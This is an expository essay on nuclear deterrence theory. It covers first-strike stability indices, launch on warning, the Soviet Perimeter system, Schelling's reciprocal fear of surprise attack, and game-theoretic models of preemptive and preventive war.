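The weight L measures how much a government cares about hurting its enemy compared with protecting itself. Each side's ratio is its cost of striking first divided by its cost of striking second, and the index is the product of the two ratios. An index near 1 means that neither side does much better by striking first, and an index near 0 means that at least one does far better.

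The following example compares two pairs of identical rivals, with L set at 0.5:

| | Protected forces | Exposed forces |
|---|---|---|
| If a side strikes first | it loses 80%, and 10% of the enemy is left | it loses 20%, and 10% of the enemy is left |
| If it is struck first | it loses 90%, and 20% of the enemy is left | it loses 90%, and 80% of the enemy is left |
| Cost ratio for each side | 0.85 | 0.19 |
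| Index | 0.72 | 0.04 |

The protected pair is more stable because even the side that strikes first loses most of its society. If war came anyway, the attacker would suffer much more in the protected pair than in the other. The index measures the pressure that the weapons would add if leaders already thought war was likely. It leaves out the value of continued peace, so a low score does not by itself predict an attack.

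Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) presented an earlier version of the method in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*. They found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time, but warned that cutting the number of weapons could reduce stability, because it depended more on the types of weapon and how they were based than on how many there were.

Spreading the same number of warheads over more missiles can make both sides' arsenals much safer from a first strike. Suppose each side has 500 warheads, with ten on each of 50 missiles in silos. By firing ten missiles, one side can send two warheads at every enemy silo and threaten all 500 enemy warheads. If each side instead puts one warhead on each of 500 missiles in separate silos, sending two warheads at every silo takes 1,000 warheads, which neither side has.

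### Launching before the attack lands

A country with vulnerable missiles can protect its ability to retaliate by firing them before the enemy's warheads arrive, which is called launch on warning. This makes silos much less useful targets, since the attacker may hit empty ones, but it also gives leaders very little time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive in perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. Officials have to spend part of that time detecting the launch, assessing it and reaching the president before the president can decide.

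Wohlstetter had pointed out that bombers could take off on a doubtful warning and turn back if no further order came, but nobody could reliably recall a missile. He therefore expected governments to wait for clearer evidence before firing missiles, which would make a quick launch less certain than its advocates supposed.

Launch on warning can deter a deliberate attack and still make war more likely overall. Suppose it reduces the yearly chance of an attack from 0.3 percent to 0.1 percent, but adds a 0.3 percent yearly chance that someone launches after a false alarm. The total yearly chance of war rises from 0.3 to 0.4 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the case for launch on warning is strongest where forces are otherwise very vulnerable. A country with submarines safely at sea gains much less from it.

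The Soviet Union developed another substitute, Perimeter, which came into service in the mid-1980s. It was meant to deliver the order to retaliate even if an attack had killed the leaders. According to the American researcher Bruce Blair and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, senior leaders would first activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the military leadership, a small crew in a deep bunker could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

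Perimeter thus resembled Kahn's Doomsday Machine less than its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests. According to these accounts, people still made the final decision, and Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but did not deploy it. Yarynich thought the system made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation would happen even if they were killed could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real.

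This is an advantage over launch on warning, but in a crisis, faulty sensors and a communications failure could convince a few isolated officers that their government was dead. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter an American attack on Soviet leaders. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed.

### Are arsenals becoming easier to destroy?

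By the 1970s most strategists thought that the superpowers' forces had become safe enough to make a disarming strike hopeless. Lieber and Press (2006) challenged that belief in *The End of MAD?*, arguing that American weapons had improved while Russian forces had decayed and China had modernised very slowly. In their model, a surprise American attack destroyed every Russian missile silo, bomber base and submarine. They reported the same result if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than assumed or only 70 percent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder than expected.

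The result depended on surprise. Lieber and Press assumed that Russia's forces were at their normal peacetime alert, with mobile missiles and submarines largely at their bases, and that Russian radars and satellites might miss an attack from the Pacific. They conceded that a strike against an alerted Russian force would probably fail. This matters because a government is most likely to consider a first strike in a crisis, when its opponent has reason to go on alert.

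Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, replied in Flory, Payne and colleagues (2006), *Nuclear Exchange*, that the article contained "so many errors" that his department had to correct the record. He denied that the United States was deliberately building weapons for such a strike. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thought Lieber and Press were more persuasive on this point, since a capability can exist without the intention (*Nuclear primacy again*, 2006). But in a letter that CISAC, his research centre at Stanford, summarised, he argued that Russian forces were better prepared than the article suggested.

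Others asked how useful such a capability would be. In the correspondence *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), Jeffrey Lantis pointed out that overwhelming American superiority had not stopped the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. Tom Sauer argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough to deter, since no foreseeable American interest would justify losing a major city. He predicted that neither Russia nor China would do much to close the gap.

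Lieber and Press made a broader argument about technology in 2017. Their Belfer Center summary of it, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. If warheads succeed or fail independently, firing two of the older ones at each of 200 silos would leave about 166 silos intact. Two of the newer ones per silo would leave about two intact, and three per silo would have roughly a four in five chance of destroying them all.

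That calculation depends on being able to use several warheads against one silo. This used to be difficult because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disturbs the next. According to Ludvik (2017) in *Article Review 88*, Lieber and Press assume that modern warheads may fail in flight but do not miss. A second warhead then matters only if the first never arrived, so there was no explosion to disturb it. Accurate warheads can also be smaller and explode high enough to cause little fallout. Lieber and Press think that expecting fewer civilian deaths could make a first strike more tempting in a crisis.

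Lieber and Press's case is weaker for forces that hide. Ludvik points out that secrecy forced them to rely on Cold War evidence about submarines, and that their analysis of how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads does not transfer directly to countries as large as Russia and China. The physicist Alvin Saperstein objected in 2018 that they had shown no serious threat to submarines at sea. They replied that the United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, and that new submarines would have to evade sensors for another 30 or 40 years. The Cold War tracking shows that submarines can be vulnerable, but it is not evidence that anyone can now find all of a major rival's submarines at once.

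Two other critics, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, accepted the figures for silos but doubted that they mattered much, because only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos. They also complained that Lieber and Press listed improvements in sensors without comparing them with improvements in jamming, decoys and anti-satellite weapons. Lieber and Press agreed that such countermeasures could work, but expected rich countries to afford them more easily than poor ones.

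Ludvik draws a similar line between large and small powers, though he adds that small arsenals have always been vulnerable. Stronger enemies considered attacking some of them, but no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it ended in such a strike. He attributes this to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography. A state able to carry out a disarming strike would therefore not necessarily order one.

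China's build-up has since changed the dispute. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found about 300 silos in three new fields, which makes Carr and MacDonald's claim about who relies on silos out of date. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China's deliverable warheads to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years. In December 2025 the US Defense Department put the total stockpile in the low 600s and still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Sauer had estimated the stockpile at 80 to 130 warheads. His prediction that China would not respond looks poor, although China may have had other reasons for the build-up.

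China's new missile silos help it even if they are easy to hit. Sending two warheads to each of 300 silos would take 600 warheads, almost two-fifths of the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy until it expired in February 2026. The attacker would also have to target silos that might be empty. But if the missiles inside are valuable and vulnerable, China has more reason to launch them on warning, and the U.S. Defense Department believes China is developing the means to do so.

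American plans for missile defence could make the forces that survive a first strike a weaker deterrent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a nationwide system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country against major powers as well as smaller ones. China and Russia called the plan deeply destabilising. Their concern makes sense in the earlier example. A defence that stopped 80 percent of incoming missiles would let through 20 out of 100, which would be a catastrophe. If only five missiles survived a first strike, the same defence would let through one on average, with a 33 percent chance of stopping all five.

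Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, reached the same general conclusion about the superpowers. Nationwide defences usually eroded first-strike stability, though a small system against accidental launches or minor nuclear powers might not. Cost may limit this effect. A Pentagon study that Kent led in the 1960s, described in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American damage-limiting system for less than it would cost the United States to build. If that is still true, Golden Dome is more likely to give China a reason to build more missiles than to leave it unable to retaliate.

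## The fear of being struck first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which opens with the example of a burglary, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could drive two sides to war when both prefer peace and reason correctly. The paper later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think the householder expects him to shoot, which would give the householder a reason to shoot, and so on without end. Schelling saw the same problem in a gang under police pressure. The gang may want to kill the members most likely to inform, who may then inform to save themselves.

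### When striking looks safer than waiting

Suppose that peace costs a government nothing, a war in which it strikes first costs it a, and a war in which its rival strikes first costs it b. Let p be the probability, in the government's own estimate, that the rival will attack. Striking costs a for certain. Waiting costs b with probability p, so its expected cost is pb. Striking is therefore better when pb is greater than a, which means when

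p > a / b.

If b is 100, the threshold depends on a as follows:

| Cost of striking first (a) | Chance of attack above which striking is better |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20% |
| 60 | 60% |
| 100 | none |

In the last row, the government has no reason to strike even if it is certain an attack is coming, because it would suffer just as much whether or not it struck first.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, a to b. If new weapons made both kinds of war a thousand times worse, a government would need the same level of fear to justify striking. If they made only being struck first worse, raising b from 100 to 300 while a stayed at 60, the threshold would fall from 60 percent to 20 percent. Forces that can survive an attack help because they bring a close to b, which raises the threshold.

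The cost ratios in the earlier example of Kent and Thaler's index can be read as thresholds. A government with protected forces would have to believe an attack on it was at least 85 percent likely before striking first, while one with exposed forces would need to believe it was only 19 percent likely.

The simple formula assumes that striking first is equally useful whether or not the rival is already attacking. It probably isn't, since some of the rival's weapons may have left by then. If a war in which both sides strike at once costs m, the threshold becomes

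a / (a + b − m).

With b at 100 and m at 80, it rises from 60 to 75 percent when a is 60, and from 20 to 50 percent when a is 20. So if the attacker is likely to be late, a preemptive attack is less attractive than the simple formula implies. Schelling gave an equivalent rule in a footnote that compares the loss from wrongly attacking with the loss from wrongly waiting.

Neither formula includes future changes in the balance of power. A government that expects its rival to overtake it may have a motive to attack even when p is zero.

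### Two stable outcomes

With these numbers, a government's costs depend on both sides' choices:

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Government waits | 0 | 100 |
| Government strikes | 60 | 80 |

Neither side can do better by striking if the other waits. But if the other strikes, waiting means losing 100 instead of 80. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

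The table would describe a prisoner's dilemma if a surprise attack on a peaceful rival brought a gain of 10 instead of a loss of 60. Each side would then strike, whatever it expected the other to do, and each would lose 80.

Reassurance works in a stag hunt because a government that becomes certain of its rival's restraint has no reason to attack. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government with the same certainty expects its surprise attack to succeed.

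Whether a real crisis is a stag hunt depends on how much a government could gain from a surprise attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who used the stag hunt to analyse the security dilemma in 1978, thought spirals of fear arose partly because leaders did not understand them. If both sides knew for certain that they were in a stag hunt, rational leaders would seem to have little reason to choose the worse outcome.

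### Does fear compound?

Schelling wanted to know whether a small initial danger would grow as each side worried about the other's worries. He first tried assigning a separate probability to every step of "he thinks I think", but nothing connected one step to the next, so he had to guess each probability separately.

He then built a game in which peace is worth 1 to each side and a war that both start is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Each side also has some probability of attacking when it should not, perhaps through madness or a mistake, and both sides know these probabilities.

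If the probability is 20 percent for each side, choosing to wait is worth 0.64 and attacking a rival that has chosen to wait is worth 0.40, so both sides wait. Each has allowed for the other's possible madness and seen that the other has done the same, and the danger stays at 20 percent. If the probability is 80 percent for each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.10, so both attack. The change comes at 50 percent, the same threshold the second formula above gives for these payoffs.

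One dangerous side is enough to cause a war. If one side has an 80 percent chance of attacking irrationally and the other has a 20 percent chance, the safer side attacks in self-defence. The more dangerous side would otherwise have waited, but it foresees this attack and so attacks too.

Rational calculation in this game therefore does not produce a gradual spiral. Either the original danger is too small to affect either side's choice, or it is large enough to make both sides attack at once. Schelling got the same result when the sides took turns, though small risks could then accumulate. If the risk of attack was 5 percent at each of the rival's turns and a side would accept a total risk of up to 50 percent, it would wait if the rival had 13 turns left and attack immediately if the rival had 14.

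Fear compounds if people shoot from nervousness. A burglar who sees that an armed householder is frightened becomes more frightened too, which makes the householder more likely to shoot. Schelling noticed that something similar could happen in a government that decides by vote. If its members differ in how much danger would lead them to vote for war, and attendance is partly a matter of luck, a greater danger of being attacked makes a majority for war more likely.

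His most important case was an imperfect warning system, which can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. Without spending more money, officials can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence before it responds, which raises the chance that it will "retaliate" after a false alarm. Its rival is then in more danger and has reason to accept weaker evidence too.

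A simple example shows how this danger could grow. Suppose each side has a 1 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and false alarms add half a point for every percentage point of danger it sees in its rival. The first point adds 0.5 to the other side's danger, which adds 0.25 in return, and each side's total chance of attacking settles at 2 percent. If each side adds 0.9 of a point instead, the total settles at 10 percent. If each adds a full point or more, the danger keeps growing until something outside the example stops it. Schelling's equations could likewise be stable or explosive, depending on how strongly each side reacted.

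These reactions leave both sides worse off than if they had agreed to be less alert. In one version of the model, two equally dangerous sides required to have identical warning systems would do best with none, as long as surprise attack remained less attractive than peace. But such a bargain would be hard to enforce, because inspectors might count radars but could not see how much evidence a frightened official would demand before acting. Some analysts think that Soviet officials came close to acting on a false alarm during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983.

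A false alarm starts a war only if someone acts on it. In a 1960 passage in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schelling wrote that "Decisions cause war", and concluded that governments had to constrain the decisions that accidents could trigger as well as prevent the accidents. On this view, accidental war is a problem of deterrence, because an official who sees a doubtful signal still has to decide whether attacking would be better than waiting.

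### How a small doubt can spread

Schelling's rational players knew how dangerous the other side was and what it stood to gain. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) assumed that neither side knew what the other stood to gain, and found that fear could then compound even between perfectly rational players.

In one model, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. If neither arms, both get zero. A government that arms pays a cost c, which only it knows, and gains a small amount μ if its rival stays unarmed. A government that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d. Because c is always below d, each government would rather arm than be caught unarmed. Only a government whose c is below μ would arm if it knew its rival would not.

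A government that puts the chance of its rival arming at p will arm if

c < pd + (1 − p)μ.

When μ is very small, this condition is almost the same as p > c/d, the earlier threshold in different notation. Unlike before, governments have different thresholds and cannot see each other's.

Suppose that d is 100, μ is 0.8, and a government's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. Then 1 percent of possible governments are aggressive enough to arm whatever happens. The risk of facing one of them makes arming worthwhile for any government with a cost below about 1.8, which raises the share that arm to 2.2 percent. That larger risk makes arming worthwhile up to a cost of about 3, and the share rises to 3.8 percent. Each government can work through these steps without waiting for the other to act. After 11 steps the share has passed half, and after 14 every possible government arms.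 Two governments that would both have been happy to stay unarmed end up in an arms race because each saw a 1 percent chance that the other would arm whatever happened.

Fear keeps spreading only if some governments have costs just above those of the last group it reached. Suppose instead that 1 percent of governments are aggressive and the other 99 percent have costs between 40 and 80. As before, arming becomes worthwhile for any government with a cost below about 1.8, but none of the peaceful governments has a cost that low. The doubt therefore stays at 1 percent, and the peaceful governments can safely ignore it.

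Baliga and Sjöström state the dividing line exactly. Let F(c) be the probability that a government's cost is c or less. The fear spreads to everyone, however small μ is, if

F(c)d ≥ c

for every possible cost. In the first example F(c) is c/80, so F(c)d is always at least c. In the second, at a cost of 30, F(c)d is only 1. The spread also stops if one government's preferences are public knowledge, since its rival then knows what it is dealing with.

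This is an important correction to Schelling's all-or-nothing result, but it requires each government to think that its rival's threshold could lie almost anywhere. Rivals that have watched each other for decades may know more than that. The argument also depends on leaders reasoning through a long chain of other people's possible fears, which real leaders may not do. But a leader who felt that the situation was explosive might reach the same decision without that reasoning.

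### When talk can help

Talk might seem unable to stop such a spiral, because every government in the model wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. If they all make that claim, none of them learns anything from it.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found a pattern of messages that can keep governments from arming when truly aggressive ones are rare. They divide governments into three groups. Normal governments, which have the highest costs of arming, send a friendly message and mean it. Very tough governments also send a friendly message, but they intend to arm. Fairly tough governments, which lie between the two, send a hostile message. If both messages are friendly, normal governments stay unarmed. If both are hostile, neither side arms, because each knows the other is only fairly tough. If the messages differ, both arm.

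A fairly tough government will admit its toughness because it cares most about matching its rival's actions. Sending a hostile message makes an arms race more likely, but it removes the risk of being caught unarmed. The admission also helps everyone else. Once the fairly tough governments have identified themselves, a gap separates the few very tough governments that pretend to be friendly from the many normal ones. This gap stops fear from spreading, as in the second numerical example.

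A normal government will occasionally trust a liar and suffer for it. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a liar is Hitler, who in 1935 signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's and later abandoned it. Their example of a hostile message comes from Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later signed successful arms agreements with it. These examples make the three groups easier to picture, but Baliga and Sjöström chose them to fit the theory, so they do not test it.

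The result has limits that matter for surprise attack. Baliga and Sjöström point out that talk cannot fix a faulty warning system, because the problem there is not doubt about what the rival wants. Talk also helps little if striking first brings a large advantage. The situation may then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a side that believes its rival's promise of restraint learns only that it can attack safely.

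### The option of backing down

In a real crisis, a frightened government can usually give way as well as strike or wait. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied game-theory models that remain completely stable even though striking first is better than being struck first. He identified four conditions that together ensure this stability, and concluded that the usual argument relies too heavily on first-strike advantages alone.

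Being able to back down can remove a government's reason to strike first. Suppose it would lose 60 units by striking first, 100 by being struck first and 20 by conceding the dispute. If it could not concede, it would strike if it thought its rival was more than 60 percent likely to attack. If conceding reliably ends the danger, it should never strike, because it can lose 20 instead of 60. Its rival can work this out too, and so has no need to fear a preemptive attack.

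This argument fails if the rival is likely enough to attack even after a concession. If the probability of that is r, conceding has an expected loss of 20 + 80r, which exceeds 60 when r is above one half. The argument also fails if making the concession would be worse than striking first. A government might think this about surrendering its independence, but few would think it about a dispute over a distant ally if the alternative were nuclear war.

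Even a successful nuclear first strike would probably do the attacker great harm, which makes giving way more attractive. In Baliga and Sjöström's bargaining model (*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, 2019), one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive if conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other more inclined to hold back. If the model is right, spirals of fear should be rarer between countries that can destroy each other than between countries with much less to lose.

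But the hope that the other side will back down also encourages brinkmanship. If a government deliberately raises the danger from 5 to 25 percent, a rival with a threshold of 20 percent and no acceptable way to concede has a reason to strike. Schelling's two best-known ideas therefore conflict. The historian Francis Gavin recounts in the Texas National Security Review that Schelling advised President Kennedy in July 1961 that any use of nuclear weapons over Berlin should serve to signal resolve and raise the perceived risk, rather than mainly to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, a senior American defence official, later objected that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, until somebody decided to seek the advantages of a first strike instead.

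### How often has this fear caused a war?

Wars rarely begin mainly because one side fears being struck first, according to Dan Reiter's 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*. Reiter counted a war as preemptive if the attacker acted mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found only three among the interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. The first two are debatable, since leaders in both cases had other strong motives.

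Lindley's *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) gives a much larger figure. It classes between 19 and 33 percent of 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 as preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 percent, or about 23 wars. Three wars would be about 4 percent of that list.

The two counts are compatible. Lindley included almost any war that a state satisfied with the existing order started against a state that wanted to change it. His data did not show how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. If Reiter is right, nearly all of Lindley's 23 wars were preventive, though some may have been neither preventive nor preemptive, because a satisfied state can attack for reasons other than self-protection.

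Both counts also depend on data that contain many errors. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz reviewed the 95 wars from 1816 to 2007 in the Correlates of War list, a standard dataset that Lindley used in an earlier edition. In more than 30 percent of the wars, they thought at least one key entry, such as who started the war or who took part, needed correcting. Correcting such errors could noticeably change Lindley's percentages but is unlikely to increase Reiter's count of three wars tenfold.

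Preemptive attacks may be rare partly because attacking first does political damage that simple models leave out. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders expected Egypt and Syria to attack that day. Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected a preemptive air strike, partly because she feared losing American support if Israel appeared to have started the war. In the terms used above, p was close to 1, but the possible loss of an ally meant that a was at least as large as b.

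First-strike advantages might also cause harm without causing preemptive wars. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a page from an online course, explains that such advantages seldom exceed the costs of war but still leave less room for a settlement. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost each of them 10. Each would accept any share above 40, so any division from 40–60 to 60–40 would satisfy both. If striking first raises a country's chance of winning to 55 percent, each will demand at least 45, which halves the range of possible bargains. A misjudgement or a stubborn leader could then more easily cause a war that isn't preemptive.

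The historical record is less informative about nuclear rivals. Reiter's cases come almost entirely from wars fought with conventional weapons, in which a country that waited too long could usually recover. There have been few serious crises between nuclear powers, and none has ended in a preemptive nuclear attack. If there had been 20 such crises, the probability of seeing no attack would have been about 1 percent if each crisis had carried a 20 percent chance of one, but 36 percent if each had carried a 5 percent chance.

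A risk of that size would be tolerable if a country stood to lose a border province, but even a 1 percent risk per crisis would be alarming if it stood to lose most of its population. Over 30 crises, the total risk would be about 26 percent. Preemptive wars are rare, which is good evidence that leaders seldom act on this fear, but it doesn't show that the danger is small enough to ignore when one such decision could destroy both sides.

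## The fear of a rival's growing lead

A government that expects no attack may still want a war now, because it thinks it would win today and lose in ten years. The historian A. J. P. Taylor believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Fearon (1995) quotes Taylor in *Rationalist Explanations for War* but argues that the prospect of decline does not by itself explain a war.

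War harms both sides, and a rising state has good reason to avoid one while it is still weak. It could offer the declining state land, trade or influence worth more than that state could expect to gain by fighting. Fearon asked what prevents the two from making that bargain.

His answer is the commitment problem. Once the rising state is stronger, it can demand better terms, and no court or police force can hold it to the old ones. The declining state foresees this, so it gives little weight to promises about the future and judges the offer mainly by what the rising state can hand over today, which may not be enough.

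Neither state has to be malicious or mistaken about the other. In Fearon's model, each knows the other's strength and aims perfectly, and both would like to avoid the losses of war. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, its control of so much oil would have given it great leverage over the American economy, though it would not have invaded the United States.

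Better information can make war more likely. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders grew more certain of what he wanted and less willing to let him have it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that theories that attribute war to uncertainty explain this case poorly.

### A two-period example

Suppose two states must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. Whoever wins a war this year takes both prizes. The declining state's chance of winning is p1 this year and p2 next year, and a war reduces its payoff by c. Its expected payoff from fighting this year is therefore 2p1 − c.

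If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rising state will offer only just enough to prevent a war. A war at that point would be worth p2 − c to the declining state, and if that is negative, the declining state will accept nothing rather than fight. It therefore fights now if

2p1 − c > 1 + the larger of p2 − c and 0.

Suppose that its chance of winning is about to fall from 80 to 20 percent. Its choice then depends on the cost of war:

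| | War costs 0.1 | War costs 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting this year | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Most it can get this year by waiting | 1 | 1 |
| What it can expect next year | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total value of waiting | 1.1 | 1 |
| Best choice | fight | wait |

When war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, fighting leaves the rising state with an expected 0.3. Both states would do better by splitting each prize 80–20, which would give the declining state 1.6 and the rising state 0.4. But next year the rising state will be able to keep 0.9 of the prize without provoking a war, so it will have no reason to hand over 0.8.

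The rising state would give up all of this year's prize, since it would still get 0.9 next year. But the declining state would also need at least 0.5 next year to keep the peace, and it can count on only 0.1. War would still break out even if the declining state could set next year's terms. The rising state would fight for anything less than 0.7, so the declining state could get at most 0.3. Waiting would then be worth 1.3 to the declining state, less than the 1.5 it needs.

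The condition for war can be met only if p2 and c are each smaller than 2p1 − 1. If the declining state has an 80 percent chance of winning today, it fights only if its later chance would be below 60 percent and the war would cost it less than 0.6. A state with an even chance or worse today never fights in this example, however steep its decline.

Fearon points out that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit itself to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight now. But fighting next year would be worth only 0.1 to it, so nobody would believe a threat to fight unless it got more than that.

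A rising state can sometimes do better by giving away sources of strength than by making promises. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. Great powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. Promises alone may be especially weak for AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that a financial penalty that looks heavy today might be trivial to a country made far richer by powerful AI.

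### Fast and slow decline

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the prize is worth 1 every year, the winner of a war keeps it for good, and each year counts for 10 percent less than the year before. The prize is then worth 10 in total today. If war does damage worth 1 to a declining state that has an 80 percent chance of winning, the state values war now at 7.

If the declining state's chance of winning will be 78 percent next year, a war then would be worth 6.8, or 6.12 in today's terms. It loses 0.88 by waiting a year, which the rising state can make up out of this year's prize. The rising state can give up a similar amount every year while the declining state's chance falls by two points a year for 30 years, so the declining state never has a reason to fight. But if its chance will fall to 20 percent by next year, a war then would be worth only 0.9 in today's terms.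 It would lose 6.1 by waiting, about six times as much as the rising state could give it this year.

Powell gives a general rule. Peace saves whatever a war would destroy, and the two states can bargain over that saving. If the shift in power from one period to the next is worth more than the saving, bargaining breaks down. In one version of his model, war destroys a share w of the prize for good, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining state then fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than

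w / (1 − w).

That is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, 25 if it would destroy a fifth, and 50 if it would destroy a third.

Sometimes the concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to credibly promise restraint may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Powell describes later work in which Fearon found that states can keep trading territory peacefully if each small concession only slightly changes each side's chance of winning a war. War becomes possible when one small piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, changes that chance abruptly.

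### What retaliation changes

An assured second strike makes preventive war much less attractive by increasing the attacker's losses. In the two-period example, the declining state no longer wants to fight if its losses from war would be 0.6 or more, and losing its cities would be far worse than losing both prizes. Powell's rule also implies this. If war would destroy half the prize, the declining state would prefer to fight only if its chance of winning were going to fall by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

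A secure arsenal also makes decline tolerable to a government, because it limits how much the state can lose. A state that can still destroy a rival that has overtaken it may have to give way over trade or a distant ally, but the rival can't safely demand that it give up its independence.

The motive returns if the rival may soon be able to escape retaliation, perhaps through a disarming strike or a defence that could stop the surviving missiles. In the two-period example, the declining state would at worst get nothing next year. But a state that can no longer retaliate could lose much more than the prize, since its rival could attack it or dictate terms.

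Call that loss L, and let r be the probability that it will happen if the declining state waits. If both L and the cost of war are enormous compared with the prize, fighting now is better when approximately

r > c / L.

This has the same form as the threshold for a preemptive attack, except that r refers to a future loss rather than an imminent strike. Suppose L is 1,000. If the rival's arsenal is still so small or exposed that war now would do the declining state only 200 in damage, that state has a reason to attack once it thinks the future loss is more than 20 percent likely. If the rival can already retaliate and do 900 in damage, the state has to think the future loss is more than 90 percent likely.

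Mutual assured destruction therefore keeps the preventive motive weak, even when one side is worried about the future, because c is almost as large as L. The motive is strongest against a rival that is vulnerable now but may soon be safe from retaliation.

### Arming in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments. Economic growth seldom changes the likely outcome of a war by tens of percentage points within a year or two. Because a state chooses whether to make a military investment, its rival can try to deter it by threatening preventive war.

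Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails if the rival can see the investment perfectly, because a state does not start a weapons programme that it knows would provoke an attack. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake identifies the delay between investing in weapons and benefiting from them as the main innovation in their model. The delay gives the other side time to attack.

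Hidden weapons programmes upset this arrangement, as a simple game shows. Suppose a strong state can't tell whether a weaker one has a weapons programme. If the strong state attacks, it loses 20 and ends any programme there. If it holds back and the weaker state is arming, it loses 100. The weaker state would gain 40 from having the weapons, lose 10 by building them, and lose 60 if attacked.

The strong state would have no reason to attack a weaker state that never armed, but arming would then be safe. It would always attack one that always armed, and the weaker state's spending on weapons would be wasted. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. The weaker state arms 20 percent of the time, which makes holding back as harmful to the strong state, on average, as attacking. The strong state attacks 75 percent of the time, which leaves the weaker state no better or worse off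 for arming, and four out of five of those attacks hit a country with no weapons programme.

The proportion of attacks that are mistaken rises when the strong state loses less by attacking. If it loses only 10, the weaker state arms 10 percent of the time, and nine out of ten attacks are mistaken. The threat of attack discourages more arms programmes, but the strong state also attacks on weaker suspicion.

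Better intelligence helps even when far from perfect. With these numbers, the weaker state would do better not to arm if the strong state had more than a 30 percent chance of detecting a programme and attacked only when it detected one. The strong state would then have no reason to attack on suspicion alone.

Debs and Monteiro conclude that governments may strike without conclusive evidence that their rival is arming. They apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. Such an attack could be a reasonable gamble given the information available, but a government can also exaggerate weak evidence to justify a war it wants for other reasons.

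### How the two fears combine

A rising state would normally prefer to wait, since its position improves with time. But it can also understand why its declining rival might attack. If it concludes that an attack is likely and that striking first would help, it has its own reason to start the war.

In a version of the two-period example with a war cost of 0.1, the declining state has an 80 percent chance of winning if it attacks first but only 65 percent if the rising state does. The rising state then expects 0.3 from a war its rival starts and 0.6 from one it starts. Peace could bring it 0.9, even if it gave up everything this year. It would therefore prefer to wait if it felt safe, but it does better to attack once it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to attack.

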